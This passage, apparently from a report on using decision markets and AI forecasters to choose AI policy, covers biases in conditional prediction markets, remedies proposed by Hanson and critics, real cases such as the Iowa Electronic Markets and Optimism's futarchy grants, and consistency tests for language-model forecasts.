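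Suppose B is at 59 cents and a trader pays 61 cents for it, putting it ahead of A. If trading stops before the truth comes out, the trader loses 2 cents on average. If the truth comes out first, the trader either gets a refund or makes 39 cents. The average profit is about 10 cents, so the purchase makes sense even though B is the worse coin.

Let *r* be the chance that the truth about B is revealed before trading stops. If B is ahead, the organiser will flip it unless traders learn that it always lands tails, which happens with probability 0.41*r*. The price of B is therefore 0.59 / (1 − 0.41*r*), or 74 cents when *r* is one half. In that case, half the time nothing is revealed before trading stops, and the organiser flips B even though A would have been better.

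That mistake costs only one percentage point, but the same arithmetic lets much worse coins win:

| Chance that the truth comes out in time | Price of B with a 59% chance of heads | Lowest chance of heads at which B still matches A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60.2 cents | 58.8% |
| 25% | 65.7 cents | 52.9% |
| 50% | 74.2 cents | 42.9% |
| 75% | 85.2 cents | 27.3% |

Suppose a market is used to choose between coin A, which lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B, a trick coin with a 43% chance of landing heads. If there is an even chance that news about B will arrive before the decision, B trades at a higher price than A. B's price includes the benefit of waiting for that news, but the organiser may decide without waiting.

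Suppose licensing has an undisputed 60% chance of success, while the audit law's success depends on whether auditors can find serious faults, which a pilot will establish. If ministers might decide on any day, before or after the pilot's results come out, the market could favour the audit law even if its chance of success were only 43%, so that the market's ranking of the two laws would be wrong as well as its prices.

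Traders who know only the correct ranking may also be unable to profit from it. In the discussion under *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), Bailey notes that A can be better than B when both are good, when both are bad, or in between, so no bet on that knowledge alone is safe. A trader who also knows that A has, say, a 25% chance of being chosen and B 75% can buy three contracts on A for every one sold on B, and will make money on average whenever the true gap between A and B is wider than the gap in prices. A lottery can fix those chances in advance, but every trade changes them when the decision depends on the prices.

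### Hanson's remedies

Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices, and that choosing by the prices in the second one would be a mistake. He sees both as cases of decision selection bias, so all his remedies are meant to keep news from arriving between the price and the decision.

*Decision Selection Bias* suggests letting prices decide, but measuring them only over a short period announced in advance. Traders would be paid more for information just before that period, so that it doesn't come out during the measurement. This works if traders can see which law is ahead while they can still trade, and no new information comes out after that. They then learn nothing more from the leading law's victory and only have to judge how well it would work. The short period conflicts with the previous section's defence against manipulation, which was to average prices over the final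 week. If a pilot study reported on the sixth day of that week, the average would still include five days of prices from before the results were known.

If ministers make the decision themselves, Hanson wants them to publish what they know or trade on it. Publishing works if they leave nothing out, but trading works only if they profit by revealing what they know. As the previous section explained, refunds prevent them from profiting when they reveal bad news about the leading law.

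When nobody knows the date of the decision, Hanson would hold a market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option. In the coin example, if the organiser can be sure of learning the truth by waiting, the option to wait is worth

0.59 × 100 + 0.41 × 60 = 83.6 cents,

because the organiser will flip B if it always lands heads and A if it doesn't. Coin A is worth 60 cents and B 59, so all three options are in the right order. If there is an even chance of having to choose before the truth comes out, waiting is worth the average of 83.6 and 60, or 71.8 cents, which is still the best option. The news now raises the price of waiting and no longer inflates the price of B. But Congress can take up a bill on almost any day it sits, so the organiser would need a long series of markets and enough traders for each of them.

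Hanson's last remedy is the random rejection described earlier, though he concedes that the estimates for laws that pass may remain biased. He also doubts that theory can settle how people will behave in these markets, and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

In an online discussion, Dynomight twice asked Hanson whether he was claiming that prices converge to the effect of a decision. Hanson replied that they converge to whichever conditional estimate is most profitable. He also said that the trades and the decision should use the same kind of estimate, but he would not say which kind.

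Critics often describe this as a dispute between two theories of rational choice, and say that futarchy follows the evidential one. Evidential decision theory recommends the action a person would most like to learn they had taken, while causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. In practice, the dispute matters to a legislator choosing between AI laws only if the theories recommend different laws, and they needn't if the organiser meets Hanson's conditions.

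### The charge that futarchy is parasitic

A critic writing on LessWrong in 2026 argued that these conditions aren't enough to make futarchy work, because traders will create a confounder even if there is no other. The critic imagines a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that markets approve such things only in good times, then approval is a sign of good times, and welfare conditional on approval is high. So the market approves the bull. It rejects a useful bailout because approval would be a sign of crisis.

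A safety law is more like the bailout. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% risk of a major AI harm event, or fairly safe, with a 4% risk. The law would cut either risk by a quarter, to 15% or 3%. It passes 70% of the time in the dangerous world and 30% of the time in the safe one. The conditional forecasts are then

0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 3% = 11.4% with the law

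0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4% = 8.8% without it.

The risk would be 9% if the law were imposed in both worlds and 12% if it could never pass. The market rejects the law even though it would lower the risk by three percentage points.

The critic argues that the traders' shared belief about what approval means is a superstition that would last because it is useful to them. A trader with bad news about AI in general would normally have to bet on harm both with the law and without it, and one of the two bets would be refunded. If laws pass mainly in dangerous times, the trader can put all the money into the bet on harm with the law. The critic calls futarchy a parasite on the society it governs because traders profit from their knowledge of the danger while the public lives with the wrong law.

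The bias should be worst when knowledge is scattered and each trader is unsure, which is also when a market would be most useful. When everyone already knows how dangerous the world is, traders learn little from a law's approval.

The critic's mathematics has the same form as this example, and it *assumes* that adoption is correlated with danger. But if 11.4% and 8.8% were the closing prices, the government would always reject the law, in both worlds. Rejection would then not be evidence of safety, and the risk without the law would be 12%, not 8.8%. The figures could be what traders expect early on, before much of their knowledge has reached the prices, but they can't be the closing prices of a market in which the prices alone decide.

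Near the close, a large enough trader could make money by betting against a superstition, although the critic says nobody can once it takes hold. Suppose the contract on harm under the law stands at 11.4 cents, and a trader sells it down to 8.7, just below the contract for no law. The law now passes whichever world we are in, and harm follows 9% of the time. The sales above 9 cents make money on average, and those below 9 cents lose a little. The trader needs enough capital to change the choice, and there must be no better-informed trader who might reverse it afterwards. The superstition could therefore survive in a thin market, and most markets on AI policy would probably be thin.

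There is little field evidence. The critic points to Ford, whose employees in the mid-2000s bet on how much customers would like car features if the company tested them. Contracts on the less promising features were overpriced, perhaps because traders thought Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. But Ford's managers chose which features to test, so this would be the ordinary bias that arises when someone outside the market makes the decision. Ford may also have refunded some of the bets that traders seemed to have lost.

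### How rare a lottery can be

Choosing the law by lottery would break any link between the choice and what traders know or superstitiously believe. People disagree about how often the government must use a lottery and who pays for it.

The 2026 critic calculates that a 5% lottery would leave 95% of the link between danger and adoption in place if contracts count regardless of how the law passed. The solution, as with random rejection, is to use contracts that count only when the lottery decides.

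The critic objects that markets whose decisions are sometimes made by lottery let rich companies buy policy. Suppose the lottery decides 1% of the time, and the government otherwise follows the higher price four times out of five. A company that pushes up the price of a bad law gets that law 79.2% of the time. It risks its money only when the lottery picks the same law, which is 0.5% of the time. The company could afford to stake up to 158 times what the law is worth to it, so a developer that would gain $10 million from licensing could put up nearly $1.6 billion.

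But a 0.5% chance of losing $1.58 billion is an average loss of $7.9 million, which would go to the traders on the other side. They have a good reason to trade against the developer if they can afford to tie up enough capital for so rare a payout.

Chen and colleagues' lottery, with payments adjusted for each law's chance of being picked, can reveal laws' effects and also let a government act on them, provided traders care only about their trading profits. The critic's conclusion that no payout scheme can do both is therefore too strong. Traders with a large stake in the law itself pose a separate problem, which is serious for AI.

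Some readers of these debates would use the lottery to decide only perhaps one case in a thousand, and cancel the market in all the others. The random choices would then do the public little harm, but trading would become expensive. In an ordinary market, someone who finds a contract underpriced by 10% can stake $1,000 for six months, expect to make $100, and give up $20 in interest at 4% a year. If the contract has a one in a thousand chance of counting, the trader has to stake $1 million to expect the same profit, and gives up $20,000 in interest.

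Shared collateral could reduce that cost. An organiser could run a thousand markets on different decisions and announce that only one, picked at random, will count. Since a trader can lose in only one market, the same million dollars can back bets in all of them. A thousand specialists could each put $1,000 into a pool that backs a million-dollar bet in every market, so each would again expect to make $100 and give up $20. The sponsor also saves money because it pays out in only one market.

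The pool could lose everything on one member's bad bet, so its members would need to check each other's work. Insurers could take on some of the risk instead, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's design, and one proponent expects them to do it cheaply. On these figures, small errors would again be worth correcting. But the organiser needs a thousand decisions that it can leave to chance at about the same time. Congress will not pass that many AI laws, but a regulator with many inspections to schedule, or a funder with many trials to choose from, might have enough decisions.

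*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* offers a smaller saving that doesn't need a lottery. Suppose a trader pays €50 for 100 contracts on option A and sells them for €75. If the market uses refunds, the platform must hold the €25 profit until the decision, in case it has to undo both trades. Bailey would instead use Hanson's four assets from the opening section. The trader then gets the €50 back at once, along with assets that pay €25 if A is chosen, which the trader can keep or sell. This frees capital but doesn't fix the selection problem, because dividing one asset's price by another's still gives the chance of success if A is chosen.

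The critic expects that even a rarer lottery would shift lobbying to the list of options, since any group would like a small chance of getting its policy adopted without a vote. The critic also doubts that random rejection would do as little harm as Hanson hopes, because which option counts as the change is partly convention. For example, randomly rejecting an emergency law on AI could be as drastic as randomly adopting one.

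### Designs that both sides accept

Hanson and Dynomight agree that prices measure effects when contracts count only if the choice is made by a genuine lottery. The 2026 critic thinks this holds only as long as nobody acts on the prices.

Dynomight and Hanson nearly agree about the last moments of a market with an announced closing time. Dynomight accepts that traders who know they are the last to bid should bid what they believe, but worries that everyone would wait until then and leave the market with little information to pool. Hanson thinks rewards for early information would solve this problem.

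Dynomight also wants more ordinary conditional markets, provided that people read their prices sceptically, as one piece of evidence, like observational statistics. Congress won't decide the audit law by lottery, so the remaining option is an advisory market. Congress could publish the results of any pilot and whatever else it knows, reopen trading for a short period before the vote, and then check the prices.

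## What decision markets have done in practice

In February 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, began letting people trade on how each possible Republican nominee would do against President Clinton that November. This market, which opened more than two months before Hanson posted his proposal, is the nearest precedent for an advisory market on the audit law.

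### Choosing a nominee

Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, argue that the Republicans could have used these prices to pick a stronger candidate than Bob Dole, who lost the election as their nominee.

Each candidate had a pair of contracts. In Dole's pair, one contract paid $1 times the Republican share of the two-party vote and the other paid $1 times the Democratic share, but both paid nothing if the Republicans nominated someone else. The two shares add up to one, so the pair paid $1 if Dole was nominated, and its price was the market's estimate of his chance of nomination. As with Hanson's four assets, dividing the price of the Republican contract by the price of the pair gives his expected share of the vote if nominated.

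On every day but one from 4 February to 13 March, the prices implied that Dole would lose to Clinton. The implied margin averaged 5.2 points, and in November Dole lost by 9.2 points of the two-party vote. The prices for his Republican rivals implied that they would beat Clinton by 0.9 points on average.

The Dole forecast was right about the winner and missed the margin by four points, which is respectable eight months ahead. But the advice to choose someone else depends on the forecasts for the other candidates, which nobody can score because those candidates weren't nominated. Those forecasts also had the bias that favoured John Edwards in the 2004 market, because a candidate who came from behind to beat Dole would have shown an unusual talent for campaigning.

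Low prices also made the forecasts for Dole's rivals sensitive to small price changes. By early March, Dole had a better than 90% chance of nomination, so contracts on anyone else cost a few cents. If both contracts in a rival's pair cost 2 cents, the forecast is a tied election. If someone then pays half a cent more for the Republican contract, the rival's expected share rises to 2.5/4.5, or 55.6%, which is an 11-point lead. Berg and Rietz acknowledge that dividing such small prices may explain some of the volatility in these forecasts. Similar contracts on an audit law with a small chance of passing would have the same problem.

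Traders exchanged nearly 9,000 contracts in those weeks, each paying at most $1, so the trades were worth less than $9,000 in total.

Berg and Rietz also looked at Colin Powell, who announced on 8 November 1995 that he would not run for president. Traders in one Iowa market bet on whether the Republican convention would consider his name, and traders in another bet on whether Clinton would win the election. Clinton's price jumped on the day Powell withdrew, and over the surrounding months it tended to fall when Powell's rose. Berg and Rietz conclude that Powell would have been a strong candidate, but the effect they estimate is small. Their regression gives Clinton a 45% chance of winning if Powell is certain to stay out and 41% if his name is certain to go before the convention. The jump on the day he withdrew is better evidence than the correlation, because that day's news was mainly about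 Powell rather than the economy or Clinton.

The 2004 Iowa prices can likewise be checked only for the candidate who was nominated. They implied that John Kerry would get 50% of the two-party vote if the Democrats nominated him, and he got 48.8%. They implied 55% for Edwards, but he wasn't nominated, so that forecast can't be checked. Users of Manifold and Metaculus now ask what would follow if a given candidate won. These questions are closer to questions about policy, but the forecasts can still be scored only for the candidate who wins.

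### The expected cost of a war

Before the US invaded Iraq in 2003, the betting exchange Tradesports had a contract that paid only if Saddam Hussein lost power. In *Using Markets to Inform Policy*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) used the contract's price to track the probability of war and compared it with oil and share prices. When the probability rose by ten percentage points, oil rose by $1 a barrel and the S&P 500 fell by 1.5%. At that rate, a rise from 0% to 100% would go with a $10 rise in the price of a barrel and a 15% fall in share prices. They circulated the analysis before the invasion and report that the relationships seem to have held up afterwards.

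There was no conditional contract, so the researchers inferred the effect of war from prices that moved together. A confounder can easily distort this kind of inference, but the case was unusually favourable because news about the war accounted for a large part of the daily movements in both oil and share prices.

The average of 15% also covered very different possibilities. From the prices of share options, Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, estimated a 70% chance that war would cause a fall of up to 15%, a 20% chance of a fall between 15% and 30%, and a 10% chance of something worse. Using the midpoints of the first two ranges, and assuming a 40% fall for the third, the expected loss is

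0.7 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 22.5% + 0.1 × 40% = 13.75%.

More than 60% of that comes from the two worse ranges, which together had only a 30% chance. When the immediate consequences turned out better than expected, the industries and countries most sensitive to war news recovered. This is consistent with the forecast but is a weak test of it, since traders had thought a mild outcome most likely. Forecasts of the damage from AI would be at least as hard to check, because most of the expected damage may come from disasters that probably won't happen.

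Comparing the price of a contract on the audit law with the share prices of AI companies would be a poor way to judge the law's value. A bill in Congress would rarely be the main news about those companies. Shareholders would also lose money if audits were expensive, but wouldn't gain in proportion to the deaths that audits prevent among other people.

### Choosing which experiments to repeat

The best test of a decision market comes from social science, where published experiments often give different results when repeated. Repeating experiments is expensive, so researchers have to choose which ones to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used traders' prices to choose most of them.

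The study began with 41 experiments that other researchers had run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018. For two weeks in November 2021, 162 researchers and doctoral students traded contracts that paid out if a repeat of the experiment found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Each participant received tokens worth $50 ($8,100 in total), and together they made 4,412 trades.

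The traders knew in advance that the organisers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest closing prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the remaining 17. A winning contract paid one token for an experiment in the top or bottom group and 8.5 tokens for one drawn at random. The 8.5-token payout is the inverse of the 2-in-17 chance of being drawn, as in Chen and colleagues' design.

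| Group | Average closing price, as a probability | Successful repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 highest | 86.6% | 10 of 12 |
| 2 drawn at random | about 63% | 0 of 2 |
| 12 lowest | 29.6% | 4 of 12 |

The prices contained information about the results. Their average Brier score was 0.188, better than the 0.249 from forecasting a 54% chance of success, the actual success rate, for every repeat. But 26 results are too few to be sure how good the prices were. Holzmeister and colleagues set a strict standard for statistical significance in advance, and they describe the link between prices and results as only "suggestive".

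An unpaid survey was nearly as accurate as the market. Before trading, the same people had estimated each experiment's chance of success, and their average estimates had a Brier score of 0.202. The difference from the market's score could easily be due to chance. Holzmeister and colleagues say a simple poll may be a good substitute, since it takes less work. This weakens a legislator's case for building a market before trying a panel.

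The result also depended on the definition of success. If an experiment counts as successful when its new estimate doesn't differ significantly from the original one, six of the top 12 succeeded and nine of the bottom 12 did. The order reversed largely because small original studies give imprecise estimates, which are compatible with almost any new result. The traders weren't forecasting this measure, so the reversal doesn't count against them, but it shows how much depends on the wording of a contract, even in a field where people agree on how to run the experiment.

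The choice in this study was also easier than a choice between laws, because repeating an experiment reveals whether its result holds up without affecting whether it does. Traders only had to judge 41 existing findings, while traders in the audit market would have to judge how the law would change the world. The study still provides evidence that a group of experts can trade sensibly under a rule with random selection and adjusted payments, even when they know that trades on most of the middling experiments will never pay anyone.

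### Paying people before the results arrive

An earlier project planned to use the same payment rule on a much larger scale. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe their part of a DARPA programme to rate the credibility of about 3,000 findings in social science. Other teams would repeat only about 100 of the studies with new participants, and test about 150 findings on other existing data.

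In the first round, 508 eligible people registered and 218 of them traded. They made 1,729 trades on 300 findings. That is fewer than six trades per finding, while Holzmeister and colleagues' market averaged 108 per experiment. The number of eligible people later grew to more than 1,500, but only about 150 were active.

Liu and colleagues worried that people would lose interest because even the selected studies would take a year to produce a result, so they gave monthly prizes for forecasts in a survey. They scored these forecasts with a method called surrogate scoring, which compares each forecast with a substitute for the truth estimated from everyone's forecasts and corrects for how often the substitute is wrong.

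Suppose the substitute is wrong 20% of the time in each direction, and someone forecasts a 70% chance that a finding is true. The ordinary Brier score is 0.09 if it is true and 0.49 if it is false. When the substitute answer is "true", the surrogate score is

(0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.6 = −0.043,

and when the substitute answer is "false", it is

(0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.6 = 0.623.

If the finding is true, the forecaster gets the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The average is 0.09, which is the same as the score for the correct answer.

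Liu and colleagues saw participation rise after they began giving the prizes. A panel on AI laws could also use quick payments, but the correction requires an estimate of how often the substitute is wrong. The researchers could estimate this from hundreds of similar questions, but there are far fewer AI laws. Like reciprocal scoring, the method is also weak when forecasters share a mistake.

### Markets that govern

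Some organisations built on blockchains have gone further and let market prices determine their decisions. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar 2024), a talk from the company Butter, describes two main branches of this approach. MetaDAO bases decisions on the price of its own token, while Butter uses "conditional funding markets" to choose which projects get grants, based on forecasts of some measure of success.

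For each proposal, MetaDAO opens two markets in its token, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. The proposal passes if the token's price in the first market exceeds its price in the second by more than a margin set in advance. For example, at hypothetical prices of $10.40 and $10.00, the proposal would pass if the margin were less than $0.40.

This avoids one of the worst problems with forecasts about AI, because traders don't have to wait years for an outcome. Once MetaDAO has decided, traders hold tokens or money they can use at once. But quick settlement also makes the forecasts hard to check. If the token still sells at $10.40 after the proposal passes, that only shows that traders haven't changed their opinion.

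The token price also doesn't measure effects on people who don't hold the token. A proposal that makes holders richer and other people worse off would therefore be expected to pass. That is tolerable when an organisation is deciding how to spend its own money, but the risk from AI falls largely on people who own no part of the AI companies. There is no token whose price rises when a disaster becomes less likely, so a government would need a contract on the disaster itself, which would take longer to settle.

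### Optimism's grants

In 2025, Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, ran a more direct comparison between a prediction market and its Grants Council. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, each chose five projects to receive 100,000 of the network's OP tokens. The aim was to increase "total value locked", the value of the assets that users have deposited in projects on Optimism and related networks.

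Forecasters traded with play money, which Optimism gave out according to their reputation in its community. It promised real tokens to those who won the most. The contest began on 27 February and was due to run for three weeks. Butter, which ran the markets, averaged each project's price over the 24 hours to noon on 20 March. The markets closed on 12 June, at the end of Optimism's governance season.

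A commenter on Optimism's findings estimated that the market had predicted an increase of about $239 million in the value of deposits, while the actual increase was about $31 million. If those figures are right, the forecast was almost eight times the actual increase. The commenter also noted that measuring the result in dollars adds noise, because the value of deposits changes with asset prices as well as with the amount people deposit.

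Choosing the highest forecasts would have exaggerated the total even if the forecasters had not been optimistic on average. Suppose 20 projects would each attract $6 million, and the forecasts contain random errors with a standard deviation of $5 million. The five highest forecasts will average about $12 million, twice the true figure, because choosing the highest forecasts mostly selects those with large upward errors. For the same reason, a government that chooses the AI law with the best forecast should expect the result to fall somewhat short of that forecast, and by more when it has many laws to choose from.

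The prices may also have measured the wrong thing. Hajjar describes the aim of such a market as learning the chance of a desirable outcome if the decision is made. In the grants contest, that means forecasting how much a project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. Suppose one project would grow by $20 million with a grant and $19 million without it, while another would grow by $8 million with a grant and $1 million without it. The first has the higher forecast, but a grant adds only $1 million to its growth and adds $7 million to the second's. A choice between audits and licensing doesn't have this flaw, because both laws are judged by the same outcome, national risk. If the other sources of bias are absent, the law with the lower forecast risk is safer.

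Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that projects with grants appeared to attract more deposits after three months. After adjusting for each project's earlier growth, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. With five projects on each side and no clear effect from the grants, we can't tell from the contest whether the market or the council chose better.

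The incentives also had problems. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) reports that a script had read percentages as decimals, treating a profit of 790% as 7.9. Percentage profit was supposed to make up 75% of a forecaster's ranking, so Optimism had to recalculate the rankings and the payments. Even without the error, rewarding the top of a ranking encourages gambling, because a careful forecaster who makes a steady 20% will finish behind a reckless one who gets lucky.

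In the discussion under Optimism's *Futarchy experiment*, one participant objected that the market would help create the success it was supposed to predict. The grant would support whichever project people expected to win, and the forecasters would have a reason to support it too, even if another project was more desirable. For example, someone who has bet on a project can deposit money in it. Indicators for AI laws would need protection from this kind of influence, especially those a company can change by itself, such as the number of incidents it reports.

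The Uniswap Foundation, which is behind a large cryptocurrency exchange, announced in *Conditional Funding Markets* that it would use the pilot's method to award two grants of $450,000 each. Repeated grants could eventually build a record of the markets' accuracy, because results arrive within months and there are always more projects to fund.

### Why people rarely trade on the effects of AI laws

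No exchange seems to have run a busy market on how an AI law would change the risk of harm. Asterisk's count of policy markets showed that bettors mostly trade on whether something will happen. One reason may be that bets on a law's effects are refunded if the law doesn't pass. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. When Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, bets on whether it would become law could be settled, but any bets on what it would achieve would have been refunded.

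If he had signed it, they would have had to wait years. This combination of refunds and delays can distort prices as well as discourage trading. Suppose a market on the running example opens at the start of 2027. Congress has a 30% chance of passing the audit law by the end of that year, contracts that aren't refunded pay out at the end of 2031, and money invested elsewhere earns 4% a year. A trader who thinks a harm event is impossible wants to sell the contract on harm under the law at its price of 12 cents. To do so, the trader must deposit the other 88 cents of the possible $1 payout.

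If the trader is right, the average profit is 30% of 12 cents, or 3.6 cents. But the exchange holds the deposit for one year if the law fails and five years if it passes, an average of 2.2 years. The trader loses 7.7 cents of interest on average, so selling loses money even for someone certain that no disaster will happen.

| | Harm with the law | Harm without the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the contract counts | 30% | 70% |
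| Average time until the exchange returns the deposit | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Interest lost per dollar deposited | 8.8 cents | 15.2 cents |
| Price above which a complete sceptic would sell | 22.7 cents | 17.8 cents |

Sceptics therefore may not bring down a price that is too high. The contract conditional on the law passing can become more overpriced than the one conditional on it failing, simply because the law is less likely to pass, and this would make the law look dangerous. An exchange could remove most of the distortion by paying interest on deposits. It would still have to persuade people to study a question when their trades will probably be refunded.

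Ordinary bettors have little reason to trade in these markets. They like events that many people follow and argue about, and they avoid subjects on which a few insiders may know the answer. Tradesports once offered contracts on the next retirement from the Supreme Court, and hardly anyone traded them. Employees of AI developers have the same kind of advantage over the public on questions about safety. A market with few traders is also cheaper to manipulate.

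A sponsor can make up for some of this. The scientists in Holzmeister and colleagues' market waited almost two years for their winnings, since the last replications finished in October 2023, but they were trading with someone else's money. If a foundation gave 162 experts on AI policy $50 each, it could probably get them to trade too. But a survey might also provide those experts' considered opinions, and the funding wouldn't shorten the wait for a result.

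People can also disagree about what the result is. The Iowa Electronic Markets had contracts on how many Senate seats each party would win in 1994. The day after the election, before all the votes had been counted, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama switched from the Democrats to the Republicans, which left room to argue about which party his seat counted for. AI laws offer more room for argument. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require independent audits. SB 53 would have met the condition "a California AI safety law by the end of 2025", even if some traders had assumed that such a law would require audits.

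## Using AI systems to forecast under alternative policies

Comparing ten AI policies on ten outcomes, at each of five speeds of AI progress, takes 500 forecasts. A panellist who spends ten minutes on each forecast needs more than 80 hours, and few panels would do that even once, let alone every month.

A language model could make all 500 forecasts. Companies already sell forecasts of this general kind. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British firm Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. AI systems could also help control for confounders by making a separate forecast for each combination of their values. Five yes-or-no confounders would turn the 500 forecasts into 16,000, which would mostly mean a larger computing bill. Astral Codex Ten reports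 that at least one company already estimates causes and effects from many conditional forecasts, though nobody has studied how well this works.

### A pipeline for the audit law

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system that they developed at the investment firm Bridgewater. An organiser could adapt it to the audit law like this:

1. The organiser writes out the condition in full, including the text of the bill, the date, and whether Congress passes the law in the usual way or someone imposes it with everything else unchanged.
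2. Several copies of a language model search the news independently, each choosing its next search in light of what it has already found.
3. Each copy writes down its reasoning and gives a probability of harm with the law and without it.
4. A supervising model lists the points on which the copies disagree, searches for facts that would settle them, and produces a combined forecast.
5. A formula corrects the combined forecast for known biases.
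6. The organiser checks that the forecasts fit together, and saves the evidence, instructions and model version so that anyone can trace the cause of a change next month.

The repetition matters because a single run may miss an important article or rely on the wrong historical comparison. If forecasts have a standard deviation of four points across runs (an invented figure), the difference between one run with the law and a separate run without it has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, about as large as the six-point effect in the running example. Averaging 30 runs of each reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about one point.

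Alur and colleagues found that a simple average of the forecasts from different runs was hard to beat. When they asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it gave outliers too much weight and did worse than the average. Having a supervisor model look for missing facts worked better.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a study of models' forecasts on real events, found that adding news helps overall but can lead models to overreact to recent events, rely on rumours or depart from the question's definitions. For example, a model that finds twenty articles about Illinois's SB 315 may forecast the effect of that law instead of the federal one.

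Correcting for bias also needs care, because it can change the estimated effect of a policy. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so an event with an 85% chance may get a forecast of 60%. The usual remedy is to push forecasts away from 50%, for example by multiplying the log odds by a constant. A constant of 1.5 changes forecasts of 12% with the law and 18% without it to 4.8% and 9.3%. The law's estimated benefit falls from 6 percentage points to 4.5, but rises from a third to nearly half of the risk without the law. An organiser can estimate the constant from ordinary questions that have resolved, but has no resolved questions about AI disasters to test it on, so it would be sensible to publish the uncorrected forecasts as well.

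### How AI forecasters do on ordinary questions

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

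The superforecasters last took part in 2024, however, so the Institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time, and plans a new round with human forecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines are racing against a snapshot. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result.)

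Entrants also receive a market price with each market question. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it after adjusting for the number of entrants. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A high rank on these questions may therefore partly reflect staying close to the price, and forecasters estimating the effect of an audit law would have no such price to copy.

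In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches, but accepts that AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

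One question in the Cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. AI systems now seem to forecast such questions about as well as skilled people do. But these contests don't test whether the systems can estimate the effects of such a restriction.

When the Institute tested models available around 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Institute's experts expect gradual improvement, and think AI systems still trail the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Forecasting under the five speeds of AI progress may be especially difficult, because a model told to adopt the view that progress will be fast tends to raise its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

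### Tests that don't have to wait

An organiser can find some errors on the day of the forecast by asking several related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. Let *A* be the passage of the audit law and *B* a major AI harm event. Then

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*).

Suppose a model gives the law a 30% chance of passing, harm under the law a 12% chance, and both together a 6% chance. These answers conflict, because the first two imply a 3.6% chance of both. The conflict could change a decision. The law looks helpful if the risk of harm under it is 12%, since the risk without it is 18%, but dividing 6% by 30% puts the risk under the law at 20%, which makes it look harmful.

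If the model offered to trade at these probabilities, a trader could make a certain profit. The table shows the gains in cents:

| Trade | Law fails | Law passes, harm | Law passes, no harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell a contract on "law and harm" for 6 cents | +6 | −94 | +6 |
| Buy a refundable contract on harm under the law for 12 cents | 0 | +88 | −12 |
| Buy 0.12 of a contract on the law passing, at 30 cents each | −3.6 | +8.4 | +8.4 |
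| Total | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency. They wrote sets of related questions, asked the model each question separately and checked whether its answers obeyed ten rules of probability. They counted an inconsistency as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

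OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, violated the rule above in 41% of the sets based on questions from forecasting sites and 66% of those based on news articles. It violated the averaging check described earlier for panels in 47% and 45%, respectively. In more than half the sets that asked the same question in two ways, its answers differed by more than the threshold. Current models probably do better, but *Telling the Future* says that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability.

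Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, those with fewer violations of the *A*-and-*B* rule also tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 in the two sets of questions. This is partly because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

Consistent answers can also be wrong about the policy's effect. The imaginary forecasters Ada, Ben and Chloe disagree about whether the audit law helps, but each could give a consistent set of numbers.

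### Predicting experiments and policy changes

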